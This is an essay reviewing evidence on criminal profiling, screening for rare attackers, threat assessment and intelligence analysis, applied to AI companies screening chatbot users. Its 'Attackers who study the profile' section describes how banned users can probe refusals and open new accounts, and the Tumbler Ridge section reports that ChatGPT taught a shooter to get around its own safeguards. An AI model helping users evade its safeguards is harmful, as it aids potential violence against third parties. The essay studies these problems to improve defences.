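In the 2000 experiment, five profilers scored eight percentage points higher than 20 psychics. No difference between the profilers and any other single group was statistically significant, so Kocsis and colleagues pooled all the other groups, including the low-scoring police officers and psychics. The profilers then did significantly better on three of seven measures. Bennell and colleagues used the same procedure to compare psychologists with everyone else, and the psychologists also tended to do better. This calculation used only group averages, so it ignores variation within groups and probably exaggerates the significance of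 the differences. The profilers did better in 2004, but only three took part.

Some answers were also hard to score objectively. Participants had to say whether the offender was short, average or tall, but one of Bennell's co-authors, who is 5 feet 7 inches, might well describe someone as tall when Bennell, who is 6 feet 4, would describe the same person as short. Other questions asked whether the offender felt remorse or had fantasised about killing beforehand, which even the investigating officer might not know.

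In 2008, Kocsis and two colleagues replied to the 2007 review. They argued that investigative experience does not make someone a profiler, so Snook and colleagues should not have grouped experienced investigators with profilers. They also objected that the review left out some of Kocsis's data, and that it was contradictory to criticise Kocsis's experiments as flawed and then rely on them. They thought the results showed that qualified profilers make more correct predictions than other people, and they suspected their critics of promoting a rival school of profiling.

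In *The Importance of Knowledge Cumulation and the Search for Hidden Agendas* (2010), Snook, Eastwood and colleagues answered that readers who dislike the mixed group can use the other analysis. They had found no way to separate the missing data from results already published, and Kocsis declined when they later asked him for it. They denied any hidden agenda. Their most important point is that only 19 of the 447 people behind the .32 figure were profilers, and some of those 19 may have taken part more than once. A more cautious statistical model might have widened the intervals enough to include zero.

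Kocsis is right about the investigators, so .32 is the fairer figure. But the argument over the experiments' quality doesn't help profilers much, because experiments too weak to count against profiling couldn't support it either.

Even if the profilers' advantage is real, it may not come from the crime scene evidence. Many of the characteristics in these tests are common among offenders, and criminologists have published figures for them. Suppose that among people who commit a certain kind of serial crime, 90 per cent are men, 70 per cent have a previous conviction and 60 per cent are under 35. Someone who gives the most common answer to those three questions will be right 73 per cent of the time on average, without looking at the crime scene. Snook and colleagues suggest in their 2008 article that any police officer who knows the research could match the profilers in this way. This remains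 a hypothesis until an experiment tests how well such an officer would do. But to show that crime scene evidence adds anything, profilers have to do better than the base rates, not just better than psychics.

### Why detectives believe weak profiles

Most detectives in the surveys were happy with the advice they received, although Alison and colleagues note that it very rarely led them to the offender. One reason is that profiles often contain statements that no arrest could contradict. In *Toulmin's philosophy of argument and its relevance to offender profiling* (2003), Alison and three other researchers analysed 21 profiles from major investigations and found that nearly 80 per cent of the claims had no supporting argument. Snook and colleagues report that 55 per cent of the 880 statements that predicted something about the offender were unverifiable and 24 per cent were ambiguous. Only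 28 per cent were falsifiable. One FBI-style prediction was that acquaintances would consider the offender odd, which would be hard to disprove for almost anyone arrested for murder.

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. Alison, Smith and Morgan tested whether it extends to descriptions of strangers. They gave two groups of police officers the same ambiguous profile, then described the real offender to one group and a very different, invented offender to the other. Both groups rated the profile's accuracy at an average of 5.3 out of 7. The researchers then repeated the test with a genuine profile, using senior officers and forensic professionals. More than three quarters of each group rated it at least somewhat accurate, whichever offender they had read about.

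In an experiment by Hayes and Kocsis, police officers also saw a closer match between a profile and the offender when they believed a professional profiler had written it. Kocsis, who helped run the experiment, is the main defender of profilers' abilities. Hayes compares profiles to horoscopes in Ohio State University's *Police judge criminal profiles based on who writes them, study finds*.

Profilers' own accounts of their cases dwell on the successes. Snook and colleagues re-examined a profile that FBI profilers had published in 1986 as an example of their work. Of its 29 predictions, the profilers discussed the 11 (38 per cent) that were correct and not the 18 that were wrong. The most famous success, the psychiatrist James Brussel's profile of New York's "Mad Bomber" in the 1950s, is also less impressive than it sounds. Brussel reportedly predicted that the bomber would be wearing a buttoned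 double-breasted suit when the police caught him. But the *New York Times* had published the profile, and the bomber, George Metesky, was following the coverage. Investigators found Metesky through an employer's files on disgruntled workers.

Vague profiles can do damage. After Rachel Nickell was murdered in London in 1992, the psychologist Paul Britton profiled the killer as a lonely man with deviant sexual fantasies. Britton first wrote the profile on a whiteboard that was later erased, so nobody can check whether it matched the written version the police used. The police thought Colin Stagg fitted the profile, and witnesses had placed him near the scene. An undercover officer exchanged letters with him for months, hoping to draw out fantasies like those in the profile. The judge excluded the undercover evidence, and Stagg went free after more than a year in custody.

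*The current role and contribution of "behavioural investigative advisers"* (Sigurdardóttir, Rainbow and colleagues, 2023) reports that forensic tests in 2004 linked Nickell's killing to Robert Napper, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2008. It also reports that Napper murdered another woman and her four-year-old daughter after Nickell's death.

AI developers' descriptions of likely misusers can be read just as generously. If a company expects "low to medium resourced actors", almost any incident short of a major state operation will seem to confirm the profile. A more specific profile, such as "one person, less than $1,000, no laboratory training", would be easier to prove wrong.

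### Nine profiles of one killer

Police forces usually keep profiles confidential, so researchers rarely see one, let alone several of the same offender. Kim Rossmo, a criminologist at Texas State University, compared nine in a 2023 study of the Golden State Killer, who committed burglaries, rapes and at least 13 murders across California between 1974 and 1986. For years detectives thought they were looking for several people, so they commissioned separate profiles. In 2018 the police used the DNA of distant relatives to identify the killer as Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer.

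Rossmo compared the 130 predictions in the nine profiles with what is known about DeAngelo. Of these, 47 per cent were right, 33 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent remain unknown. Excluding the unknowns, 59 per cent were right. The best profile was 75 per cent accurate and the worst 29 per cent, but a detective could not have told which was which before DeAngelo's arrest. Later profiles were no more accurate than earlier ones. The profiles contradicted each other on 10 per cent of the predictions. For example, some predicted extreme guilt and others a lack of remorse.

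These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. For example, it is safe to predict that a serial rapist will reoffend. Profiles with more predictions tended to be less accurate (r = −.70), which suggests that some profilers scored well by making only obvious predictions. Rossmo also judged the predictions by himself, and another researcher might have disagreed about some of them.

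Profilers did comparatively well on DeAngelo's social relationships, personality, intelligence, psychological disorders, geography and criminal behaviour. They did worst on age, work and personal circumstances. Detectives need details like age and work to search databases, which don't record traits such as social awkwardness. Predictions about social life and psychological disorders were also among the vaguest, which may partly explain why so many of them looked correct.

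Rossmo cites a more favourable British review, in which Goldblatt judged 72 per cent of 114 predicted characteristics correct and 19 per cent incorrect, so DeAngelo may have been an unusually hard case. Even with that accuracy, though, a detective would not know which predictions to ignore.

### Linking crimes

Profiling looks stronger when investigators ask less of it. In crime linkage, an analyst uses behaviour to judge whether the same person committed two crimes, without trying to say what that person is like. This requires consistency, and also that different offenders behave differently enough to tell apart, but it doesn't require homology. (Analysts who group cyberattacks by their methods rely on much the same idea.)

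Researchers usually measure success with the AUC, or area under the curve. If an analyst scores every pair of crimes for similarity, the AUC is the chance that a random pair by the same offender scores higher than a random pair by different offenders. A value of .5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. *Linking crimes using behavioural clues* (Bennell, Mugford and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 19 studies that reported 146 AUCs. The values ranged from .45 to .96, and most showed moderate accuracy, which by a common convention means between .7 and .9. The results depended most on the type of crime, the kind of behaviour and the police area.

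This is much better evidence than any for psychological portraits, but it has limits. About 79 per cent of the studies used British data. Researchers can also test predictions only on solved crimes. Offenders who act the same way each time may be easier to catch, so solved crimes may make linking look easier than it is.

A linking method with a good AUC can still produce many false links. For example, 200 burglaries by 40 burglars who committed five each form 19,900 pairs, of which only 400 are by the same person. An AUC of .9 roughly allows a threshold that catches 70 per cent of the true pairs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. That would give 280 true links and 1,950 false ones, so only about one flagged pair in eight would be correct. The AUC doesn't show this because it is largely independent of how common true links are. Detectives can still make good use of such a list if they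 have another way to check it, such as DNA.

Police can fail to link crimes to the same offender when he changes the type of crime he commits and where he commits it. Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, began with burglary, then moved on to rape and later murder, relocating hundreds of miles along the way. Detectives in Visalia suspected that their burglar had become Sacramento's rapist, but Sacramento's detectives apparently did not accept this. DNA connected the rapes to the later murders only in 2001.

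### Ranking suspects

A profile can also help the police decide whom to check first. In Operation Lynx, an English serial rape investigation, the police had more than 12,000 suspects and a partial fingerprint that a computer could not search for. They gave priority to white men aged 35 to 52 who lived in two parts of Leeds and had a record of minor offences. The age range came from victims, the area from a geographic profile (an estimate of where an offender lives, based on where the crimes happened) and the minor record from behavioural profiles. A search by hand eventually led them to Clive Barwell, whose DNA matched.

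A single success proves little, especially when the behavioural profile supplied only one of several criteria. But there is good reason to expect profiles to be more useful for ranking suspects than for identifying the culprit, because a good profile can save many more checks than a poor one adds. Suppose the police have 12,000 suspects and the culprit is among them. If they check in random order, they will need about 6,000 checks on average. If they use a profile to choose 1,200 suspects to check first, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the culprit is in that group, the average falls to about 3,000. If the profile is poor and the chance is only 5 per cent, the average rises to about 6,300. These figures assume that the police eventually check everyone and have a reliable test, such as a fingerprint.

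Both conditions were missing in the Stagg case. The police treated one man's resemblance to the profile as a reason to concentrate on him, and they had no physical evidence to show that they were wrong. A developer that uses a profile to decide which accounts its investigators look at first is closer to Operation Lynx, but if it bans everyone who fits the profile, it loses the safeguard of checking each match against other evidence.

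### Has profiling improved?

Research on profiling has become more rigorous. Bryanna Fox and David Farrington reviewed 426 studies from 1976 to 2016, half from the final decade. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of their 2018 review, researchers increasingly used advanced statistics, and accuracy ranged from moderate to strong where it had been tested. But Sigurdardóttir and colleagues, who also discuss the review, note that few studies test whether profiles are accurate or useful. Ward's (2024) student dissertation on eight articles from 2023, *Quality Of Recent Offender Profiling Research*, found larger samples but continuing problems with methods.

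Britain has changed its practice more than most countries, largely because of the Stagg case. Its profilers are now called behavioural investigative advisers and work for the National Crime Agency. They no longer claim to describe the offender's personality or to solve the case. In a 2024 study, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues examined 77 of their reports from 2016 onwards. The advisers gave grounds for 99 per cent of the reports' claims, which numbered about 1,300, whereas most claims in the 21 older profiles had no support. They also stated how likely most claims were, though only in words such as "possible" or "probable".

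A claim can be wrong even when grounds are given for it. Nearly two thirds of the grounds were the advisers' own explanations of what had happened, and only 8 per cent were citations of research. Sigurdardóttir and colleagues judged that 95 per cent of the reports offered potentially helpful analysis of the crime, but only 40 per cent seemed likely to open up new lines of enquiry. One researcher rated all the claims, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. The three advisers whose work was reviewed also contributed to the final manuscript. The researchers consider this a strength, but it makes the favourable verdict less independent.

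The study did not test whether the advisers were right, and it reports that no data exist on the accuracy of the advice. About 61 per cent of the claims, or nearly 800 predictions, were at least possibly verifiable once the police had solved the case. The agency could compare many of these with the offenders it has since identified.

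## Can a profile pick out a rare attacker in advance?

A profile that would have saved the detectives in Operation Lynx months of work could be almost useless to a developer screening its users. The detectives had a list of suspects that turned out to include the rapist. The developer has far more people to consider, and there may be no attacker among them.

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Suppose also that its profile is remarkably accurate, flagging 90 per cent of the attackers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. The company would flag 90 attackers and 999,999 harmless people, so only about one flag in 11,000 would point to an attacker. If each flag took a reviewer ten minutes, about 90 people would have to work full-time for a year to review them all once.

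The profile does contain information. A random user has a one in a million chance of being an attacker, and a flagged user is 90 times as likely to be one. But 90 times a tiny number is still a tiny number. The company can improve matters only by wrongly marking far fewer people:

| False positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Attackers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
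| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on what the company does with the users it flags. A reviewer might reasonably read 112 conversations to find one attacker. But if the company wants at least one in ten of the people it reports to the police to be a real attacker, it can flag only about eight harmless users per million. Showing that a profile is that accurate would be hard. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below eight per million, the company would need to run the profile on roughly 370,000 accounts it knew to be harmless and get no false alarms.

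Companies therefore screen in stages. If human reviewers were as accurate as the profile, flagging 90 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless users, they would reduce the million flags to about 10,000 harmless people and 81 attackers, or one attacker in 124 people. A third, equally accurate stage would leave about 100 harmless people and 73 attackers. These figures assume that errors at each stage are independent. But the software and the reviewer might both flag a novelist's convincing scene of a shooting, because they assess the same text. New evidence, such as a record of a gun purchase, would help more than a second reading.

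The difficulty of finding a rare case also depends on how closely it resembles the cases around it. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* points out that a needle in a box of black granules may be easier to find than a bamboo needle in a stack of bamboo shoots. Some rare misuse is distinctive. Software can recognise known images of child abuse, however few people upload them, by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list. A plan to shoot people has no such fingerprint, and most of the words in it also appear in fiction, news and angry jokes.

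### Whom to check, and how often

Even a weak profile might help a company decide which users to check most often. Press proved in 2009, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, that the obvious rule of checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are can be no better than ignoring the profile. Under that rule, someone nine times as likely to be an attacker gets nine times as many checks.

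Press imagines a population with exactly one attacker. Person i is the attacker with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each check picks one person at random, with probability qᵢ of picking person i. If person i is the attacker, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, just as getting a four takes six rolls of a die. The expected number of checks is therefore the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the population.

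The sum equals N, the number of people, whether the checker ignores the profile or follows it exactly. In the first case, every qᵢ is 1/N. In the second, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term in the sum is 1.

Raising qᵢ slightly reduces the expected number of checks by pᵢ/qᵢ² per unit of probability added. If that figure were higher for one person than for another, the checker could do better by moving some checks to the first person. The best rule therefore makes it equal for everyone, so qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone nine times as likely to be the attacker should get only three times as many checks. Under this rule, the expected number of checks is the square of the sum of the square roots of the pᵢ.

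Take ten people, one with a probability of 0.64 and nine with 0.04 each:

| Rule | Checks on the likeliest person | Checks on each other person | Expected number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| In proportion to probability | 64% | 4% | 10 |
| In proportion to the square root | 31% | 8% | 6.76 |

Under the proportional rule, finding the attacker takes 1.6 checks on average if the attacker is the likeliest person, but 25 if the attacker is one of the other nine, because most of the checks then go to the same innocent person. Under the square-root rule, the averages are 3.25 and 13.

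The result holds even for a group of ten, so it can't be caused by the huge number of people who aren't terrorists, which is the explanation in Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*. The square-root rule uses the profile and needs about a third fewer checks than random selection, so Press did not show that all profiling is useless. It also performs better than the proportional rule when the profile is wrong. If the 0.64 probability really belonged to one of the other nine people, the proportional rule would need about 24 checks, the square-root rule about 13 and random selection still 10.

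All of this assumes that the checker keeps no record of past checks, like an airport guard who may search the same traveller every week. A checker who keeps records and never checks anyone twice should start with the most likely person and work down the list. In the example, that takes 2.8 checks on average. Going through the ten people in random order, without repeats, takes 5.5 on average, which is still fewer than the square-root rule takes, so here keeping records helps more than using the profile.

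An AI company keeps records, so Press's result is less of an obstacle for it than for an airport. But the records are less useful if a banned user opens a new account, or if someone who was harmless in June starts planning an attack in January. A reviewer may also check an attacker's account and notice nothing. Press covers this case by including sᵢ, the chance that a check on the attacker succeeds. The best rule is then to check each user at a rate proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. If two users are equally suspicious, but a reviewer would recognise one as an attacker every time and the other only one time in four, the reviewer should check the second twice as often. As detection gets less reliable, even a checker with records has to check people repeatedly, so its advantage over the square-root rule shrinks.

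Concentrating checks on the most suspicious people works much better for finding many offenders than for finding one. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police officers who frisked even the people least likely to be armed more than 40 per cent of the time. By frisking only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. A company looking for common misuse, such as fraud, is in a similar position, but looking for the one user in a million who will kill someone is closer to Press's problem.

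### Attackers who study the profile

Press's attacker does nothing to avoid a check, but real attackers can learn from being searched. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which used profiles to choose passengers for extra scrutiny. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) used statistics and computer simulation to argue that this made airports less secure than random searches would. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and see which of them the guards pulled aside. It would then assign the attack to a member who had not been pulled aside.

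Suppose guards can search ten of every hundred passengers. If they choose at random, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of being searched. If they instead search the eight passengers who fit a profile and two of the other 92, an attacker who doesn't fit has only about a 2 per cent chance. A group that has confirmed which of its members don't fit the profile can send one of them.

A large enough group is likely to get someone past even a good profile. If the profile has a 90 per cent chance of flagging each member, independently of the others, a group of ten still has a 65 per cent chance that at least one member passes. A group that already knows the profile can skip the test flights and recruit someone who doesn't fit it. Testing depends on the profile staying the same until the attack, and on members being able to tell whether the guards singled them out. Guards can make it harder by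 changing the profile, hiding who fits it and keeping some searches random.

Chatbots are easier to probe than airports, since one person can open several accounts and doesn't have to fly anywhere. A user who is refused or banned learns that something in the conversation gave them away. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones (2026) that people planning violence often work around a ban and carry on. The magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle from jamming, without saying why, and got a seven-point list of advice. A company can use identity checks to make new accounts harder to open, or watch a suspicious account without telling its owner, but a possible attacker who is only being watched can keep using the chatbot.

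### What real attackers had in common

In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil, who led the US Secret Service's research, studied 83 people who had attacked a prominent public figure in the country since 1949 or had come close to doing so. They found no useful profile of such attackers. Direct threats were also a poor guide, since fewer than one in ten had threatened the target or warned the police. But the attacks were rarely sudden, and many of the attackers had spent weeks or months choosing a target, planning, and telling others about their interest in the target.

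The agency's first study of school attackers covered 37 incidents between 1974 and 2000 and also found no profile. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, but in 81 per cent of the incidents at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. Threat assessors call this leakage. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, found no uniform profile among 119 lone-actor terrorists either, but about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism.

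These figures are encouraging, but they cover only people who attacked, so they don't show how often harmless people say similar things. Investigators also question an attacker's friends more closely than anyone questions the friends of someone who only talked, and after a killing, a friend is more likely to remember a remark about killing people. Suppose 80 per cent of attackers tell a chatbot about their plans, and one harmless user in a thousand writes something similar. Among 100 million users with 100 attackers, the company would flag 80 attackers and about 100,000 harmless users.

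### Following conduct instead of type

Threat assessment starts from this research. A threat assessment team asks whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, rather than whether they resemble past attackers. The process usually begins when a teacher, relative or colleague reports a worry. Practitioners with mental health and police experience then gather what different people know about whether the person has a grievance, has chosen a target, has tried to get a weapon or has recently lost a job or relationship. They decide how to intervene, perhaps with treatment, support at school or removal of weapons, and later check whether the danger has changed.

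The method has a large statistical advantage over screening because it assesses only people whom somebody has already reported. Suppose that five in every 1,000 people reported to a team would attack if nobody intervened, and that the team correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. About one in 23 of the people it flags would be a real attacker. If a company applied the same method to its 100 million users, about 100 of whom would attack, the figure would be one in 111,000.

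Some teams use instruments such as the TRAP-18, the terrorism checklist whose early studies included only terrorists. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviours, such as leakage, fixation on a cause or person, and preparation for an attack. The other ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a thwarted career. *Some TRAP-18 Indicators Discriminate Between Terrorist Attackers and Other Subjects of National Security Concern* (Meloy, Goodwill and colleagues, 2019) compared attackers with other people who had worried the authorities. Some indicators separated the two groups and others didn't. This comparison is more useful than one with the general public, because a team needs to tell attackers apart from other worrying people. But the sample was small, and the researchers looked back at cases whose outcomes were already known. A proper test would rate people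 first and then wait to see who attacked, but a team that believed someone was about to attack would need to intervene.

There is better evidence that threat assessment improves the response to a threat. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) ran a randomised trial of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines in 40 schools. Students who had made threats were more likely to receive counselling, and less likely to get a long suspension, if their school used the guidelines. The trial couldn't show whether the guidelines prevent shootings, because shootings are far too rare for a trial of 40 schools to detect a difference.

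A chatbot company sees some leakage that nobody else does, but only what a person types. Three minutes before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University began, the man accused of it asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, according to chat logs that a local television station obtained. Many gun owners must ask that question, but he had also written about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest. These messages are much more alarming together than separately, so a system that checks messages one at a time could miss the pattern.

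Companies can't see everything their users write, either. Mother Jones reports that contracts with business customers largely keep AI companies from seeing employees' conversations. At OpenAI, this covers more than nine million users. One threat assessor who had handled about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said that most of them carried a risk of workplace violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

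On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". Mother Jones describes extensive activity involving scenarios of gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that automated software had detected the account, and that human reviewers had considered both whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, the company banned the account but did not report it because it saw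 no "credible and imminent planning".

The reviewers' own assessment is in dispute. Survivors and families who are suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the newer lawsuits also allege that the company's public relations leadership overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies that the executive in question took part or that public relations played any role, and no court has settled the matter.

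The police knew things about Van Rootselaar that don't appear in OpenAI's account of its decision. Officers had dealt with her before, and CTV News reports that she had been apprehended for assessment under the Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns from the family home and returned them after a successful court petition, though Global News (2026) reports that the two guns believed to have been used in the attack had never been in police hands. A threat assessment team would have tried to combine this history with the conversations OpenAI held, but nobody did because OpenAI decided not to report the account.

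In September 2026 an American journalist revealed some of the shooter's conversations, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its own safeguards. That is a serious criticism of the product, but a fair judgement of the June decision depends on the information the reviewers had at the time and on how many other accounts looked similar.

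The threshold itself is easier to criticise, because an attack eight months away isn't imminent. Reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still missed this one. The research on assassins and school attackers gives good reason to expect a long gap between the first signs and the attack. OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that a user need not mention a target, means or time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account if it found it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

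After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting users who came back, but found the account only after the police had released her name. A ban may be the right response to a fraudster, who might give up or go elsewhere, but when a company bans a potentially violent person, it can lose track of them while the danger remains.

Whether a report would have prevented the shooting is much less certain, since the police had already had several chances to intervene. Suppose that one in 500 accounts like this one belongs to someone who will kill eight people, and that a report gives the police a 10 per cent chance of stopping them. OpenAI would then have to report 625 accounts, on average, for each life saved. Reporting that many seems well worth doing if each report leads to a quiet conversation with someone trained for it. It may not be if armed officers turn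 up at the homes of hundreds of troubled teenagers, since some of those visits could end badly. OpenAI had cited the distress that unnecessary police visits cause.

Reporting a user to the authorities can work when the signs are specific enough. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who told ChatGPT in detail how he would murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and the police arrested him. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he had named a place, said he had bought three guns, sent her photographs of them and repeatedly called and texted her. This evidence was far more specific than a profile. He pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but his conduct outside the chats was dangerous enough to justify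 the arrest.

Human review can also miss a threat. In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI shut down her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it the next day after a human review. The police later arrested him on charges that included bomb threats.

Cases like these become public because someone died, went to court or was arrested. They leave out the people whom OpenAI flagged and who then did nothing, so we can't judge the accuracy of its decisions from them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for threats of violence that the company referred to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026)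 argues that Canada should ask for more openness rather than more reports to the police. A company can publish how many people it reported without telling attackers what gave those people away.

A review that Canada has already requested could produce such figures. The Logic reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine messages it had flagged in the previous year, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him this was under way. If OpenAI published how many of the accounts behind those messages it then reported to the police, and the police published how many of those they considered dangerous, outsiders could make a first estimate of how many harmless people the company reports for each real threat.

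## Do structured analytic techniques make judgements about threats more accurate?

A company or police force investigating a worrying account or an unexplained attack has to decide what the evidence means. Intelligence agencies have tried to make these judgements more reliable with structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias. The agencies worry most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and discount the rest.

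These techniques were optional for analysts at first. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, trace the shift to mandatory use to two failures: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Some of the Iraqi evidence came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about working on biological weapons. In 2004 a new US law required analysts to use structured techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. Agencies mostly chose techniques that looked sensible, assuming they could do no harm.

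Several of the techniques suit questions about adversaries. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what their conclusion takes for granted and ask what would make each assumption false. A team that expects only states to attack power grids might find that it is assuming criminals lack the skill, which a new AI model could give them. Indicators are events that analysts agree in advance to watch for, such as a gang advertising for people with laboratory training. In red-team role play, people plan an attack with the adversary's aims and resources, so that they don't assume the adversary thinks as they do. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, compares several explanations against the same evidence. Researchers have tested ACH far more than the other three.

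### ACH on a small case

Suppose that a company finds an intruder in its network and wants to know whether criminals or a state were responsible. ACH has eight steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses, lists the evidence, and then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent):

| Evidence | Criminals | State |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used malware that anyone can buy | +1 | +1 |
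| The intruder got in with a stolen password | +1 | +1 |
| The intruder stayed for two months and never asked for money | −1 | +1 |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses, which here means the first two rows. In the fifth, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. Criminals score −1 and the state scores 0, so the state is the more likely culprit. The analyst then checks whether a different reading of the main evidence would change the result, reports the conclusion, and lists indicators to watch for, such as a late ransom demand.

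Bayes' theorem gives a different answer because it starts from the prior probabilities, which are how likely each hypothesis was before the analyst saw this evidence. Suppose that criminals carry out 90 of every 100 intrusions at companies like this one and states carry out 10. Suppose also that the intruder stays for two months without asking for money in 30 per cent of criminal intrusions and 60 per cent of state ones. Of the 100 intrusions, 27 criminal ones and 6 state ones would then look like this case. The probability that criminals were responsible is:

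(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.33 ≈ 0.82

The evidence points to the state, but it only doubles the odds that the state is responsible, from 1:9 to 2:9. It would take four independent clues of this strength to make the state the more likely culprit.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) criticises ACH for giving no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. An analyst could add a row saying that state intrusions are rare, but neither a −1 nor a −2 against the state would express odds of nine to one. A −1 would make the two hypotheses tie, and a −2 would put criminals ahead.

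The scoring rule also doesn't count evidence that supports a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues compare a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher because it has the smaller negative total, even though almost no evidence supports it. They suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that scientists can disprove a general law but never prove it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single piece of conflicting evidence rarely rules out a claim about who broke into a particular network.

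Analysts can make the same mistake with actor profiles. Patience and careful preparation fit the usual profile of a state actor, but if criminals are nine times as common as state actors, many patient intruders will be criminals. An analyst who considers only how well a profile fits will attribute too many intrusions to the rare types of actor, which are often the most frightening.

The prior has to be roughly right, though. If criminals carried out only half of such intrusions, the same evidence would put the probability that the state was responsible at 0.67. The state becomes the more likely culprit once the criminals' share falls below two thirds. Nobody knows the corresponding shares for AI misuse well, so an analyst should at least show how the conclusion depends on them.

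### What happened when analysts used ACH

Mandel and colleagues ran their experiment on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Half took a half-day course in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and then had to use it. The other half could work as they liked and took the course afterwards.

All 50 analysts read about a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also learned 12 facts about the prisoner, such as his age group and languages, and how common each was in each tribe. They had to estimate the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the 12 facts are independent, Bayes' theorem makes the third tribe the most likely at 46 per cent, followed by the fourth at 31 per cent. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami,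 Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between a fact's rated and real usefulness | .68 | .17 |
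| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The difference in average error was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH made analysts less accurate. But the confidence interval ran from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it, so a useful benefit on this task is unlikely. ACH helped the analysts see which facts were informative, but this didn't make their probability estimates more accurate.

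Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and gave each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have named the wrong tribe, but would have had an average error of just under 0.10, less than half that of either group.

The experiment tested how analysts use ACH after a short course, not how well the method works when followed correctly. Only five of the 25 analysts relied solely on contradictory evidence, as ACH requires, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. When 18 of them listed indicators for the future, 27 of their 68 indicators could have counted for or against the conclusion, depending on circumstances. The results are still relevant to an agency that requires ACH, because the agency's own trainers taught the course and any benefit depends on how analysts use the method in practice.

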